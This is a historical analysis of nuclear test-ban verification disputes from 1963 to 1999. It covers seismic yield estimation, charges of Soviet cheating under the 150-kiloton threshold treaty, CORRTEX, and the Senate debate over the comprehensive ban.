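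The Soviet fear of espionage explains why Khrushchev would not change his position. In his memoirs he wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". His suspicion had some basis, since Eisenhower had said in 1959 that placing "qualified observers" inside the Soviet Union was valuable in itself. In late 1962 Soviet counter-intelligence had also caught Oleg Penkovsky, an officer who had told the West a great deal about Soviet missiles. Fear of spying explains less well why Khrushchev offered two or three visits. He evidently thought a few visits were worth the risk if they led to a treaty, and he withdrew the offer when it did not produce one.

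The Soviet return to testing in 1961 hardened the American position. In 1962 a panel under Bethe concluded that Soviet scientists had done much of the preparatory research for the new tests during the three-year moratorium. After that the United States would not accept an unpoliced halt to underground tests, which Eisenhower had accepted for a limited period in 1960. Yet the two sides' positions on inspections were closer in 1963 than before the Soviet tests, so the tests alone can't explain the failure to agree.

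Military demand for tests explains why the ban exempted underground testing better than disputes over verification do. In 1959 a panel that included both Bethe and Teller reported that contained underground shots could achieve the main aims of the American test programme, apart from some high-yield tests and studies of weapon effects. According to a State Department record of the discussion, Secretary of Defense Neil McElroy said that the United States would get along all right if it could test underground. A partial ban therefore hampered the weapons programme fairly little, while a comprehensive one would have hampered it a great deal. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs wrote that the country could keep its lead "only through an energetic test program in all environments". A few months later they accepted a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, on condition that the government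 made full use of underground testing.

Their worries about cheating could still have been sincere, since a commander who expects to gain from testing will naturally demand strong proof that the other side has stopped. But some of their objections to the comprehensive draft would have remained even with much better seismology, because they wanted any treaty to allow tests below the detection limit, and there would always be such a limit. The Soviet military had its own reasons to test. Burr and Montford report that it had pressed Khrushchev to end the moratorium in 1961.

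The prospect of ending fallout made the partial treaty attractive before the Moscow talks. In the spring of 1962, radioactivity from the new tests had risen so far that several scientists suggested protective measures for milk, and Dodd's resolution directly addressed the fear of fallout. Once American, Soviet and British tests had moved underground, most people had much less reason to press for a further ban, but this public relief came too late to have caused the failure in Moscow.

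The governments were in no hurry to ban all tests either. In November 1963 the non-aligned members of the Geneva disarmament committee asked the United Nations to call for a ban on all tests with adequate inspection. The United States and the Soviet Union insisted on a vaguer text. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) records that nobody seriously tried to revive the comprehensive ban until Jimmy Carter became president in 1977.

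## The 150-kiloton limit and the charges of Soviet cheating

Before Carter took office, the two governments had agreed on a more modest limit. Early in 1974 the Soviet Union proposed a comprehensive ban. After Nixon and Kissinger rejected it, the Soviets suggested a ceiling on the size of underground tests. According to the National Security Archive, the negotiators first considered setting the ceiling at magnitude 4.75, the 1960 threshold. In Moscow that spring, the Soviet side asked for a limit in kilotons instead. This made the limit harder to check, because seismometers measure magnitude. Each side needed a formula for converting magnitudes from the other's test site into yields, but had no explosions of known yield there to calibrate it.

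Seismology had little to do with the choice of 150 kilotons. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) recount in *The Politics of Verification* that the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Kissinger raised the figure before the Soviets could answer, because Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger insisted on at least 150. Stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of the three limits, but the highest interfered least with the American weapons programme.

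The limit took effect on 31 March 1976, so both sides had almost two years to test larger warheads first. A side understanding allowed for one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, since designers cannot predict a yield exactly. The treaty's original protocol required each state to share data on two past tests, including their yields, for every geologically distinct test area. Those data would have supplied the missing conversion formulas, but the exchange was to follow ratification, and the United States did not ratify. The exchange took place only in June 1988.

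### Why Soviet tests looked too large

The dispute was about measuring the size of explosions, since nobody doubted that distant stations could detect and identify one of 150 kilotons. American analysts had fitted their formula for estimating yield from magnitude to tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The hot mantle beneath those sites weakens P-waves more than the colder mantle beneath the Soviet sites does. An explosion at a Soviet site therefore had a higher magnitude than one of equal yield in Nevada or the Sahara, a difference seismologists call the bias between the sites.

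Suppose that the Soviet Union sets off exactly 150 kilotons at Balapan. The logarithm of 150 is 2.176, so the later formula for that site gives

*m* = 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176 = 6.08

An analyst who treats the explosion as if it had taken place in Nevada solves 6.08 = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*:

log *Y* = (6.08 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.67, so *Y* is about 470 kilotons

A legal test would thus appear to have three times the permitted yield. In Nevada, 150 kilotons gives a magnitude of 5.68, so the bias at this yield is 0.40. Slightly different formulas by the Russian geophysicist Vitaly Adushkin, in the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997), give an apparent yield of about 420 kilotons, which is nearly as misleading.

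American scientists had known about the problem since the mid-1960s. In 1965 the United States fired LONGSHOT, an 80-kiloton test in Alaska, and the Nevada formula put its yield at 300 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, describe two ways to measure the bias for the Soviet sites without knowing any Soviet yields. One uses surface waves, which the hot mantle hardly weakens. For 33 Soviet explosions, the P-waves and the Nevada formula gave yields three to four times as large as the surface waves did. The other uses the arrival times of P-waves, because rock that weakens them also slows them down. Both methods put the bias between Nevada and Semipalatinsk at about 0.45. Surface waves can give a wrong yield if an explosion releases strain already stored in the rock, but the arrival times provide a check.

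Once the limit was in force, the Air Force's monitoring centre began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific review panel unanimously agreed that the centre's estimates needed a correction for bias, but recommended a correction only about half as large as the seismic data suggested. Van der Vink and Paine explain that the panel wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating a Soviet test. Evernden and Marsh write that the official correction was 0.2, that the evidence at the time pointed to at least 0.40, and that the government never specified its reasons.

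The largest Soviet tests after 1976 reached magnitudes of about 6.2. The table subtracts various corrections from that magnitude, then converts the result into a yield with Evernden and Marsh's formula for large Nevada tests, log *Y* = 1.25*m* − 4.95.

| Correction for bias | Calculated yield |
|---|---|
| None | 630 kilotons |
| 0.2 (the official value from 1977) | 355 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 230 kilotons |
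| 0.45 | 175 kilotons |

The panel chose a cautious correction to avoid missing violations, but such a correction makes lawful tests look like violations. With the official correction of 0.2, the 150-kiloton explosion in the worked example would still appear to be about 265 kilotons.

Even the full correction did not bring every test under the limit. Evernden and Marsh calculated that the five largest had yields of 155 to 195 kilotons, averaging about 175. They suspected that the properties of the rock or small errors in the formulas explained the excess, and saw no technical advantage for the Soviet Union in testing at 175 kilotons instead of 150. The later Balapan formula gives about 215 kilotons for magnitude 6.2, although seismologists fitted it to a somewhat different set of magnitude readings. At this size, an error of 0.1 in the magnitude changes the estimated yield by about a third.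 Seismologists could therefore reject the idea of tests at 400 kilotons, but could not distinguish a test at 150 kilotons from one at 175.

### The laboratory directors and President Carter

Carter wanted a comprehensive ban and withdrew the threshold treaty from the Senate, where opponents might have attached conditions that ruled out such a ban. By the summer of 1978 an agreement with the Soviet Union seemed close. James Schlesinger, by then secretary of energy, took Harold Agnew, the director of Los Alamos, and Roger Batzel, the director of Livermore, to see the President and argue against it. DeWitt (1983), a Livermore physicist who supported a ban, quotes Agnew as later saying "We influenced Carter with facts", but could only speculate about which facts Agnew meant.

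Other statements by the laboratories' leaders suggest that reliability was their main argument. In September 1978 Batzel said that the credibility of the American deterrent could not "be assured for long without nuclear testing". Joseph Landauer of Livermore set out the reasons in a 1980 report. He expected that every warhead would need to be replaced or rebuilt within a few decades, that exact replacement materials might not be available, and that small changes in manufacturing could go unnoticed. He also feared that the heavier and perhaps simpler Soviet warheads would be easier to rebuild. These concerns would count against a ban even if the United States could detect every Soviet test.

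The laboratories' argument about verification was mostly about tests hidden in underground cavities. Milo Nordyke, who ran Livermore's work on treaty verification, said in 1983 that a 10-kiloton explosion in a large cavity might look like one of 0.2 kilotons. But Agnew had written to Congressman Jack Kemp in April 1977 that secret tests below 5 or 10 kilotons had relatively little military significance for either country. If he was right, a network that detected every test above 10 kilotons would have been sufficient, and his case against the treaty had to rest on the reliability of the weapons.

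Other weapons scientists disputed that case. In August 1978 Norris Bradbury, the former director of Los Alamos, wrote to Carter with J. Carson Mark, who had led its theoretical division, and Richard Garwin, a consultant there. They said that inspection and non-nuclear tests could keep the stockpile reliable, and that faults that needed a nuclear test to resolve had been "rare to the point of non-existence". DeWitt argued that the laboratories had created the problem themselves by designing such delicate warheads. He also thought they welcomed arguments about Soviet cheating because these drew attention away from reliability, where they would have had to defend their designs. His evidence for that motive is thin, but the two issues were distinct, since better seismographs could answer the concerns about cheating but not those about reliability.

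DeWitt writes that progress towards the treaty stopped after the directors' visit. But the Pentagon also opposed the treaty, and its Air Force advisers wanted tests to investigate suspected faults in stored weapons and to pursue new designs. Medalia attributes Carter's failure partly to strong opposition inside the administration. Relations with Moscow were also getting worse. In 1979 the American delegation proposed an American seismic station at Obninsk in Russia, and the Soviet Union accepted a few months later. By then it had intervened in Afghanistan, and the United States had tightened its controls on technology exports and would not supply the equipment. Reagan ended the negotiations in July 1982.

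### The charge of a "likely violation"

Three months later the seismologists Lynn Sykes of Columbia University and Jack Evernden of the US Geological Survey argued in *Scientific American* that a comprehensive ban could be verified. According to DeWitt's summary, they held that existing methods could identify Soviet explosions in rock down to one or two kilotons, and that 15 unmanned stations inside the country would lower the limit to a fraction of a kiloton. They thought the Soviet Union could hide at most two or three kilotons from such a network, even by testing in a cavity. Thirty years later the National Research Council reached a similar limit of a few kilotons. Sykes and Evernden also concluded that no Soviet weapons test had exceeded 150 kilotons, though several came close.

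Nordyke disputed their figures for cavities, and the Defense Department's research agency worked to discredit the article. But Livermore's leaders agreed with Sykes and Evernden about Soviet compliance. Michael May, a senior official there, wrote in December 1982 that classified documents had found "no evidence that the Soviets had cheated" on the threshold treaty. Batzel repeated this judgement to Congress in 1985. Their statements in the Soviets' favour are unusually credible because both men worked for a laboratory that wanted to continue testing.

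In August 1982 the columnist Jack Anderson, who had seen classified White House documents, reported that the Soviet Union might have exceeded the 150-kiloton limit as many as 11 times since 1978. An official advisory committee chaired by William Graham then reviewed Soviet compliance up to 1983. It called the evidence "ambiguous" and said it had reached no definitive conclusion, yet found a "likely violation". Arms Control Wonk's *Joint Verification Experiments* describes that finding as tortured. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated the violations as established. The administration's 1985 and 1987 reports to Congress still used the word "likely".

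The government's yield estimates were also hard to reconcile with its intelligence on Soviet missiles. From non-seismic evidence, the CIA estimated that several new Soviet missiles carried warheads of 300 to 600 kilotons. But the official correction of 0.2 put five large tests on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya before 1976 at 600 to 800 kilotons, and no known Soviet warhead was that size. Sykes pointed out that a larger correction removed the conflict. A correction of 0.35 gives 400 to 500 kilotons. His argument assumes that the Soviet Union tested these warheads at full yield, but it agrees with the purely seismic evidence.

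Officials also told Congress that seismic estimates were accurate only to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 percent of the estimates for a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Robert Barker, a Defense Department official, testified in 1987 that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might really have been as large as 300. That is roughly correct for a single estimate, but it does not mean the Soviet Union could safely test at 300 kilotons. Van der Vink and Paine calculate that such a test would have less than one chance in 40 of being estimated at 150 kilotons or lower, and an equal chance of being estimated at more than 600.

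A series of violations would be even harder to hide, because random errors tend to cancel out over many tests. Analysts could also reduce random error by combining independent measurements. If estimates from three types of wave are each accurate to a factor of two, the combined estimate is accurate to a factor of about 1.5. Neither method reduces the bias, which shifts every estimate from the site in the same direction. The best remedy was to obtain the true yields of some Soviet explosions, which the unratified treaty already provided for.

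According to Evernden and Marsh, the government was moving towards the larger correction by 1987. But in June 1988 William Burns, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told Congress that the evidence for violations had grown stronger. Asked for the reasoning, he treated the lack of proof of compliance as if it were evidence of cheating. He said that the United States could not verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and added, "That is why we say that it is likely".

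### American seismographs in Kazakhstan

Private scientists went to the Soviet Union to collect better data. In late 1985, Thomas Cochran and two colleagues at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, thought of monitoring both countries' test sites without waiting for a treaty. The council signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences in May 1986, and seismologists from the University of California at San Diego set up three temporary stations around the test site in Kazakhstan.

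The Soviet Union had suspended its tests from August 1985 to February 1987, so at first the stations had no Soviet explosions to record, but they could still help to measure the bias. Waves from a distant earthquake travel up through the same mantle rock that an explosion's waves travel down through, so a seismograph beside the test site can measure how much that rock weakens them. Evernden and Marsh called this the ideal technique. By allowing the stations, Moscow also showed that it would now let American scientists work close to its main test site.

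The administration showed little interest in extending the experiment. In 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 stations in the Soviet Union, but the White House refused. Barker meanwhile complained to the Senate that seismologists had "no hard data" to support their estimates of Soviet yields. In April 1988 an American university consortium began its own programme with the Geological Survey and the Soviet Academy, with plans for a network of about 20 stations.

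### Measuring yields with a cable

Reagan wanted a different method, called CORRTEX. Before a test, technicians drill a second hole about ten metres from the one that holds the device and lower an electrical cable into it. As the shock wave from the explosion spreads, it crushes and shortens the cable. Instruments record the shortening over a few thousandths of a second, and analysts calculate the yield from the speed of the shock wave and the properties of the rock.

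The administration predicted in 1986 that CORRTEX would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 at Soviet sites. The prediction was based on four experiments in Nevada and applied only to explosions above 50 kilotons in familiar kinds of rock. For a test near 150 kilotons, a one-metre error in the distance between the device and the crushed end of the cable changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons. Analysts must also choose which part of the recording to use. For PILEDRIVER, a 62-kiloton test in granite, a wide section of the recording gave an average estimate of 110 kilotons and a narrower section gave 60. Analysts knew which to prefer because they had experience with that rock.

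In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* found that CORRTEX would not be significantly better than well-calibrated seismic methods. Van der Vink directed the study, and its advisory panel included scientists from all three weapons laboratories, though the panel did not have to endorse the result. Administration witnesses told a House committee that the study was flawed but supplied no technical evidence when the committee asked for it.

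CORRTEX had a larger drawback for anyone who wanted a comprehensive ban. It cannot detect a secret test, because it needs a hole drilled beside the device in advance. Frank Gaffney, who wrote about the subject in 1988 shortly after leaving a senior Pentagon post, reported that officials who opposed further limits saw this as an advantage. They thought that the more time the two governments spent on CORRTEX, the easier it would be to put off a comprehensive ban. Other officials may simply have wanted a better measurement of yields.

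### The Joint Verification Experiment

The two governments agreed to let each other's scientists measure one explosion in each country. On 17 August 1988 Soviet scientists watched the American test Kearsarge in Nevada, and on 14 September Americans measured a Soviet test at Semipalatinsk.

Kearsarge embarrassed the supporters of CORRTEX. The *Washington Post* reported readings of about 155 and 163 kilotons, both above the treaty limit. C. Paul Robinson, the chief American negotiator, said that the yield was clearly below it. The Soviet news agency TASS announced that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons, exactly the planned yield. If the Soviet seismologists already knew the planned yield, their matching figure proves little. CORRTEX had not failed, since with an uncertainty factor of 1.3 a reading of 163 kilotons is compatible with a true yield as low as 125. But by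 the reasoning Burns had used in June, the test would count as a likely American violation of the treaty.

The Soviet test did more to settle the dispute, because American analysts measured the yield of an explosion at Semipalatinsk themselves, on site. One seismic estimate put the yield at about 112 kilotons. The Soviet Union also provided the yields of five earlier tests. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1990) records that on-site calibration, better knowledge of the geology and new methods of analysis had lowered American estimates for current and past Soviet tests.

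Outside scientists could not check these results because the American government refused to release the Soviet yields. Van der Vink and Paine write that Moscow had permitted their release, but a former American negotiator said the two sides had never agreed on it. Some independent evidence came from a Soviet journal, which published the yields of many older explosions in 1989. For four of them, a Norwegian station had recorded the Lg wave, which travels through the Earth's crust and so avoids the mantle that causes the bias. All four yields estimated from this wave were within a factor of 1.3 of the published ones, the accuracy claimed for CORRTEX. Four explosions are a small sample, but the station achieved this accuracy with weak signals from far away.

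### The protocols of 1990

Bush and Gorbachev signed new verification protocols on 1 June 1990. Each state had to supply geological data about its test sites and give the other these rights:

- For tests above 35 kilotons, it could send inspectors to the site.
- For tests above 50 kilotons, it could measure the yield with cables beside the explosion and use seismic stations inside the testing country.

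The protocols thus adopted both methods. The lower triggers also made large violations much harder. To hide a 300-kiloton test, the Soviet Union would have had to muffle it in a cavity until it looked like about 35 kilotons, because anything that looked larger would bring inspectors, who would find the cavity. The Senate committee's witnesses expected such a cavity to take years to build and cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and no executive branch witness expected Moscow to try.

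In February 1990 the administration stopped calling violations "likely" and said only that "past evidence suggested" them. The Senate committee went further in September and ruled out any major violation since 1976. It could not tell whether the Soviet Union had always complied or had slightly exceeded the limit a few times, but it doubted that slight violations would have had any military purpose. The full Senate then voted 98 to 0 to approve the treaty, which entered into force on 11 December. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) credits the joint experiments with making ratification possible.

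People still disagreed about whether the new protocols had been necessary. The committee thought the government's inability to determine whether violations had occurred was reason enough to negotiate them. It also judged that on-site measurements would generally be more accurate than seismic ones, and that seismic stations inside the Soviet Union might add only a little. Van der Vink and Paine reply that seismologists could have achieved similar accuracy with calibrated test sites and internal stations, and that officials who opposed a comprehensive ban had prolonged the uncertainty. The committee was right that the yields remained uncertain, but a large part of the uncertainty arose because the United States had chosen not to ratify the treaty, and ratification would have triggered the exchange of data. Bush told the Senate that he would need a period of experience with the protocols before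 he considered any further limits on testing, but he did not say how long.

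## The Senate's rejection of the comprehensive treaty in 1999

The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, two years after the Senate approved the 150-kiloton limit, and the Clinton administration then had to decide what permanent ban to seek. In April 1993 its agencies agreed on a limit of 1 kiloton, which they thought they could verify. The plan leaked, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary intervened, and the administration abandoned it. In August 1995 Clinton announced that the United States would seek a ban on tests of any yield. This ban was easier to negotiate but harder to defend in the Senate, because it covered many tests that no monitoring network could identify.

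### From one kiloton to zero

Stephen Ledogar, the chief American negotiator, testified on 7 October 1999 that all five recognised nuclear powers had begun the talks hoping for a private understanding that they could still carry out very small tests, even though the treaty's text would ban every nuclear explosion. His testimony appears in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Final Review of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2000). The five powers could not agree on a limit. The United States wanted 4 pounds of TNT equivalent, which would have allowed only hydronuclear tests, whose nuclear yield is usually far below that of the chemical explosive that drives them. American designers had enough experience to learn something from such tests. The other four powers said they needed higher yields, and Russia insisted on 10 tons, about 5,000 times the American figure.

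As word of the argument spread, states without nuclear weapons demanded a ban on tests of any yield. Clinton accepted this on 11 August 1995. The Russians, annoyed that they had received no warning, held out until April 1996. According to Ledogar, the five powers agreed in confidential talks to draw the line at criticality. Scientists could still use chemical explosives to compress plutonium, as long as no self-sustaining chain reaction began.

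Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, pointed out that the treaty sets no numerical limit on yield and does not define a nuclear explosion. He cited a Russian deputy minister who had said that hydronuclear tests were still legal. Administration witnesses answered that the deputy minister was mistaken about what his government had agreed to.

The United States had also wanted an easy way to withdraw from the treaty after ten years. Ledogar said that no country supported this, because the United States was at the same time asking the rest of the world to make the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent.

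A week before Clinton's announcement, JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, had reported that the smallest tests were of limited value to the United States. Its panel included four experienced weapons designers and the physicist Richard Garwin, who had helped create the first hydrogen bombs. The panel drew on the records of more than 1,000 American tests. A modern hydrogen bomb has two stages. The first, a fission device called the primary, contains a little gas that undergoes fusion and boosts the yield. The primary then ignites the second stage, called the secondary. The table combines JASON's findings about what designers could learn at each yield with what Garwin told the Senate in 1999 about detection.

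| Nuclear yield | What designers could learn | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 pounds | Little, because they would have to alter the device drastically to keep the yield so low | Seismology cannot separate it from a chemical explosion |
| Up to 100 tons | Something about fission before boosting, though the results could mislead | The treaty's network might sometimes miss 100 tons |
| About 500 tons | Whether the boost gas ignites and begins to burn | Good in many regions, less certain elsewhere |
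| Above about 10 kilotons | Whether the whole primary works and begins to ignite the secondary | Clear |

The abandoned limit of 1 kiloton is about half a million times as large as 4 pounds. A state could hope to test undetected in much of the range between them, and even far better seismometers would not help at the bottom of that range. Garwin compared a legal experiment using 200 pounds of chemical explosive with an illegal one that adds a single pound of nuclear yield. If the amplitude of the waves is proportional to the yield, the two differ by about 0.002 units of magnitude, which is far too little to measure.

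### The laboratory directors

John Browne of Los Alamos, Bruce Tarter of Livermore and C. Paul Robinson of Sandia, the directors of the three weapons laboratories, testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee on the morning of 7 October. That afternoon the committee's two leading members gave the Senate Foreign Relations Committee rather different accounts of what they had heard.

Carl Levin, the senior Democrat, said that the directors' statements had varied but that all three were "onboard" if the Senate wrote the administration's six safeguards into its resolution and Congress properly funded stockpile stewardship, the programme of inspections, experiments and computer models that had replaced testing. John Warner, the Republican chairman, stressed that the new computer tools would not be fully ready for 5 to 20 years, depending on the director's estimate. He had said 10 to 20 years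 a few minutes earlier. Levin replied that the programme was already in use and that the government had certified the stockpile three times under it.

Both accounts deal with reliability. Neither senator reported any view from the directors on detection or evasion, although laboratory and CIA specialists had discussed verification with the Armed Services Committee in a closed session two days earlier.

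Both supporters and opponents of the treaty claimed Tarter as an ally. Joseph Biden, the senior Democrat on Foreign Relations, submitted a list of supporters that named all three directors. Senator Rod Grams, a Republican, submitted a page of quotations headed "Former Laboratory Directors Oppose the CTBT". It included Tarter, although he was still a director and the words quoted did not oppose the treaty. He had told Senator Jon Kyl in 1997 that "from a purely technical standpoint" some testing would be useful. Siegfried Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, had given Kyl a similar answer, writing that one or two tests a year would help to validate the new tools. Yields of 10 kilotons would be enough in most cases, he wrote, and 1 kiloton would help substantially. Both men were answering a question about the technical value of testing, and a director could think tests useful and still support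 the treaty on balance. The label of supporter was also imprecise, since Robinson, who was on Biden's list, took part in the Heritage Foundation's discussion among the treaty's sceptics in 2012.

The former directors Grams quoted were clearer opponents, but in the passages he chose they said little about seismology and nothing about how an explosion might be hidden. Roger Batzel of Livermore called the treaty "unverifiable" in passing, but the reason he gave for opposing it was that confidence in the stockpile would erode. He had made much the same case to Carter in 1978 alongside James Schlesinger, who was again among the leading opponents in 1999. John Nuckolls, Batzel's successor, argued that without tests, uncertainty about reliability would grow and nobody could measure it. Edward Teller thought that in the long run many countries would be able to make nuclear weapons whatever treaties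 existed.

### Reliability without tests

Schlesinger and five other former secretaries of defense, among them Donald Rumsfeld, Dick Cheney and Caspar Weinberger, made the argument in a letter to the Senate's leaders. Like Livermore's 1980 report, they warned that ageing warheads would need replacement parts that did not exactly match the originals, and added that environmental rules now banned some of the old chemicals. In time, they wrote, nobody at the laboratories would have designed or tested a weapon. The secretaries recalled that American torpedoes in the Second World War, which the Navy had lacked the money to test adequately, ran under their targets or failed to explode for almost two years.

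They also quoted a January 1993 report by President Bush, which found that about a third of the weapon designs fielded since 1958 had needed nuclear tests to resolve problems that arose after deployment. Biden countered with a 1996 study by the three laboratories, which counted 830 findings of defects in the stockpile between 1958 and 1993. Nuclear tests had revealed fewer than one percent of them, and all but one of those tests involved weapons that had entered the stockpile before 1970.

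The two figures measure different things, so they do not conflict. Bush counted the designs that had needed a test to resolve a problem, while the laboratories counted individual findings by how each had come to light. Troy Wade, a retired Energy Department official who had spent most of his career on nuclear testing, agreed that routine inspection found the defects but said he had worked on cases where only a test could show that the repair was sound.

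Garwin thought that the government could avoid such cases by rebuilding parts early. Each year technicians took apart 11 weapons of every type, one of them completely. If they found a crack worse than those in newly made parts, he would replace the part at once rather than calculate whether the crack mattered. A part made to the original specification would be as good as new, and technicians could repeat the process indefinitely. He added that nuclear tests had mostly found defects in weapons that entered service without normal development testing, and that none of those weapons remained.

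Wade objected that designers had never meant these weapons to be rebuilt, and that after 20 or 25 years it would be very difficult to reproduce the old materials and methods. Garwin replied that the laboratories were "pretty confident" they could do it, but that he would have been happier if the country had already been producing 200 plutonium cores a year. His plan depended on a factory that did not yet exist on that scale.

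The hearing also produced a small dispute over JASON's report. Senator Sam Brownback read out a sentence saying that continued tests of up to 500 tons could add to long-term confidence in the stockpile. Garwin said he was misreading it, and the committee printed the full passage. JASON had written that such tests could help, but had ranked them below stewardship and below simple measures such as replacing the boost gas more often. It also pointed out that continuing 500-ton tests would turn a comprehensive ban into a threshold treaty. The laboratory directors had been more enthusiastic in 1995, when they said in a joint statement that 500-ton experiments would significantly reduce the technical risks. The scientists therefore largely agreed that small tests had some value for the United States, but disagreed about whether they were worth giving up a complete ban.

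### Garwin and the administration on cheating

Garwin said that the treaty's network would have a good chance of registering a 1-kiloton explosion anywhere in the world and would do much better in some places. On 23 September 1999, he said, the ground in Scandinavia had been quiet enough for instruments there to pick up an explosion of about 1 ton at Novaya Zemlya, Russia's Arctic test site.

Garwin distinguished fission bombs from hydrogen bombs in assessing what a cheater could gain. The fission bombs of 1945 weighed about 9,000 pounds each and yielded 15 to 20 kilotons. A hydrogen bomb that the United States tested in 1957 weighed about 400 pounds and yielded 74 kilotons, roughly a hundred times as much energy per pound. Garwin argued that no state could develop such a weapon with confidence unless it tested at yields that monitors would detect. He held that even stolen American designs,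 which many senators believed China had obtained, would be useless without tests.

Garwin's argument was weakest on fission bombs. He said that a new nuclear state might want to test a 5-kiloton weapon but would have little chance of hiding the test. In his prepared statement he did not mention testing in underground cavities. If a cavity reduced the signal 70-fold, a 5-kiloton explosion would look like one of about 70 tons, and Garwin conceded that the network might sometimes miss an explosion of 100 tons. His conclusion could still be right, since digging the cavity and containing the radioactive gas would be hard, but he did not make that argument.

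The administration's witnesses admitted that some tests would escape detection. Secretary of Defense William Cohen, whom Levin quoted, said that the United States would not detect every evasive test and did not need to, because it would detect any programme large enough, in the yield and number of its tests, to undermine the American deterrent. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright argued that very small tests could not be detected with or without a treaty, but that the treaty would add more than 300 monitoring stations and a right to request inspections. She also said that if there were no treaty, other countries could test without cheating.

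Opponents attacked the inspections. Each one needed the votes of 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council, and Warner noted how hard it had been for 19 NATO allies to agree over Kosovo. But Levin thought most council members would be allies or states with a strong fear of nuclear weapons. Senator Richard Shelby, the Republican chairman of the Intelligence Committee, expected the evidence to be gone before the inspectors arrived. Ledogar said the final text closely resembled the original American proposal, which the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had helped to write. They had wanted quick inspections of other countries, but they had also wanted to protect secrets at American sites, which limited how intrusive the rules could be.

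Cohen and General Hugh Shelton, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, were more cautious than Garwin about reliability. Warner reported in the Congressional Record (1999) that both men had acknowledged it might take ten years or more to learn whether the stewardship programme would work. Their support for the treaty depended heavily on the last of the six safeguards, under which the President would be prepared to withdraw and resume testing if the government lost confidence in a weapon type critical to deterrence.

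Critics doubted that any president would withdraw from the treaty. Brownback said that the United States had never left an arms control treaty in this way. Biden replied that nobody could name a case when it should have. Wade thought that withdrawal would publicly reveal a serious fault in American weapons. He also recalled that the United States had promised in 1963, as a safeguard, to stay ready to resume atmospheric tests, but had let that readiness lapse once people tired of paying for it. Ronald Lehman, who had run the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency under the first President Bush, warned that Iran had already said it would treat an American withdrawal as permission to withdraw too.

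### The unfinished intelligence estimate

The weekend before the hearings, the *Washington Post* reported that Russia might be carrying out low-yield tests at Novaya Zemlya. According to Shelby, the paper also reported that the CIA could not monitor the explosions precisely enough to tell whether they were nuclear or conventional. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, went further, telling the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the CIA had publicly acknowledged that it could not detect low-yield tests, and that the treaty therefore could not be verified.

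As Shelby described the report, instruments had detected the activity but analysts could not identify it. That was to be expected at a site where legal experiments with chemical explosives were also taking place. John Holum, a State Department official who appeared with Albright, said that the United States was doing the same at its own site and that the CIA had not concluded in its briefing that Russia had done anything the treaty prohibited.

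The intelligence agencies had not finished a new assessment either. They had last estimated their ability to monitor the treaty in 1997, and Shelby called the result "not encouraging". On 6 October Warner told the Senate that the agencies had decided, on their own initiative, to write a new estimate because of information from the previous 18 months. He said they expected to complete it late that year or early the next. Shelby had heard testimony that convinced him the new estimate would be more pessimistic, but he had nothing in writing. Senator Bob Kerrey, the Intelligence Committee's senior Democrat, had access to the same evidence, but said that the agencies revised such judgements all the time, and that after hearing the CIA's deputy director he still thought the United States could verify the treaty effectively.

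The press reports accurately described the uncertainty, but they did not show that Russia had conducted a nuclear test or that the CIA had reached a new conclusion. They were a reasonable argument for waiting for the estimate, which was not ready when the Senate voted.

### What would count as verification

Kyl presented decoupling, or muffling a test in a cavity, to the Senate as a simple way to cheat. The six former secretaries similarly wrote in their letter that a test "significantly larger" than 1 kiloton could escape notice in a cavity that weakened its signal by a factor of up to 70. They said the United States had demonstrated this with two tests in Mississippi in 1966. Only one of these, the 0.38-kiloton Sterling test, was muffled, and the two tests did not show that a state could secretly prepare a cavity for a large explosion.

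Kerrey acknowledged that there would never be enough sensors to catch a country that was "cheating at the margins". But he said that any test the United States missed would be only marginally useful and would not change the strategic balance.

Kyl and Kerrey could both have been right. Suppose that decoupling is as easy as Kyl thought and that a state hides a 5-kiloton explosion. Kerrey could answer that, by JASON's estimate, a useful test of a hydrogen bomb takes more than about 10 kilotons, and that experts generally think a cavity could hide no more than about that much. The hidden test would not change the balance between the United States and Russia. Whether that is good enough depends on the adequacy standard, because the same test could still assure a new nuclear state that its first bomb worked, which would matter a great deal to its neighbours.

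Shelby set the strictest standard. He said he was not confident that the United States could detect "any and all nuclear explosions prohibited under the treaty". The treaty prohibited even a one-pound explosion, so no conceivable instrument could have met that standard. Kerrey objected that no treaty is absolutely verifiable. He asked instead whether the United States could catch violations that mattered, a test close to the one Paul Nitze had made famous in 1988. Nitze was on Biden's list of supporters.

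Both sides had trouble keeping their arguments consistent. Supporters said that very small tests were almost worthless to a cheater, yet the American laboratories had asked in 1995 for tests of 500 tons. If such tests would have helped American designers, they would presumably help Russian designers too. Garwin would reply that they help an experienced laboratory maintain its existing weapons but do not allow it to create fundamentally new ones. That is plausible, but narrower than the claim that the tests are almost worthless.

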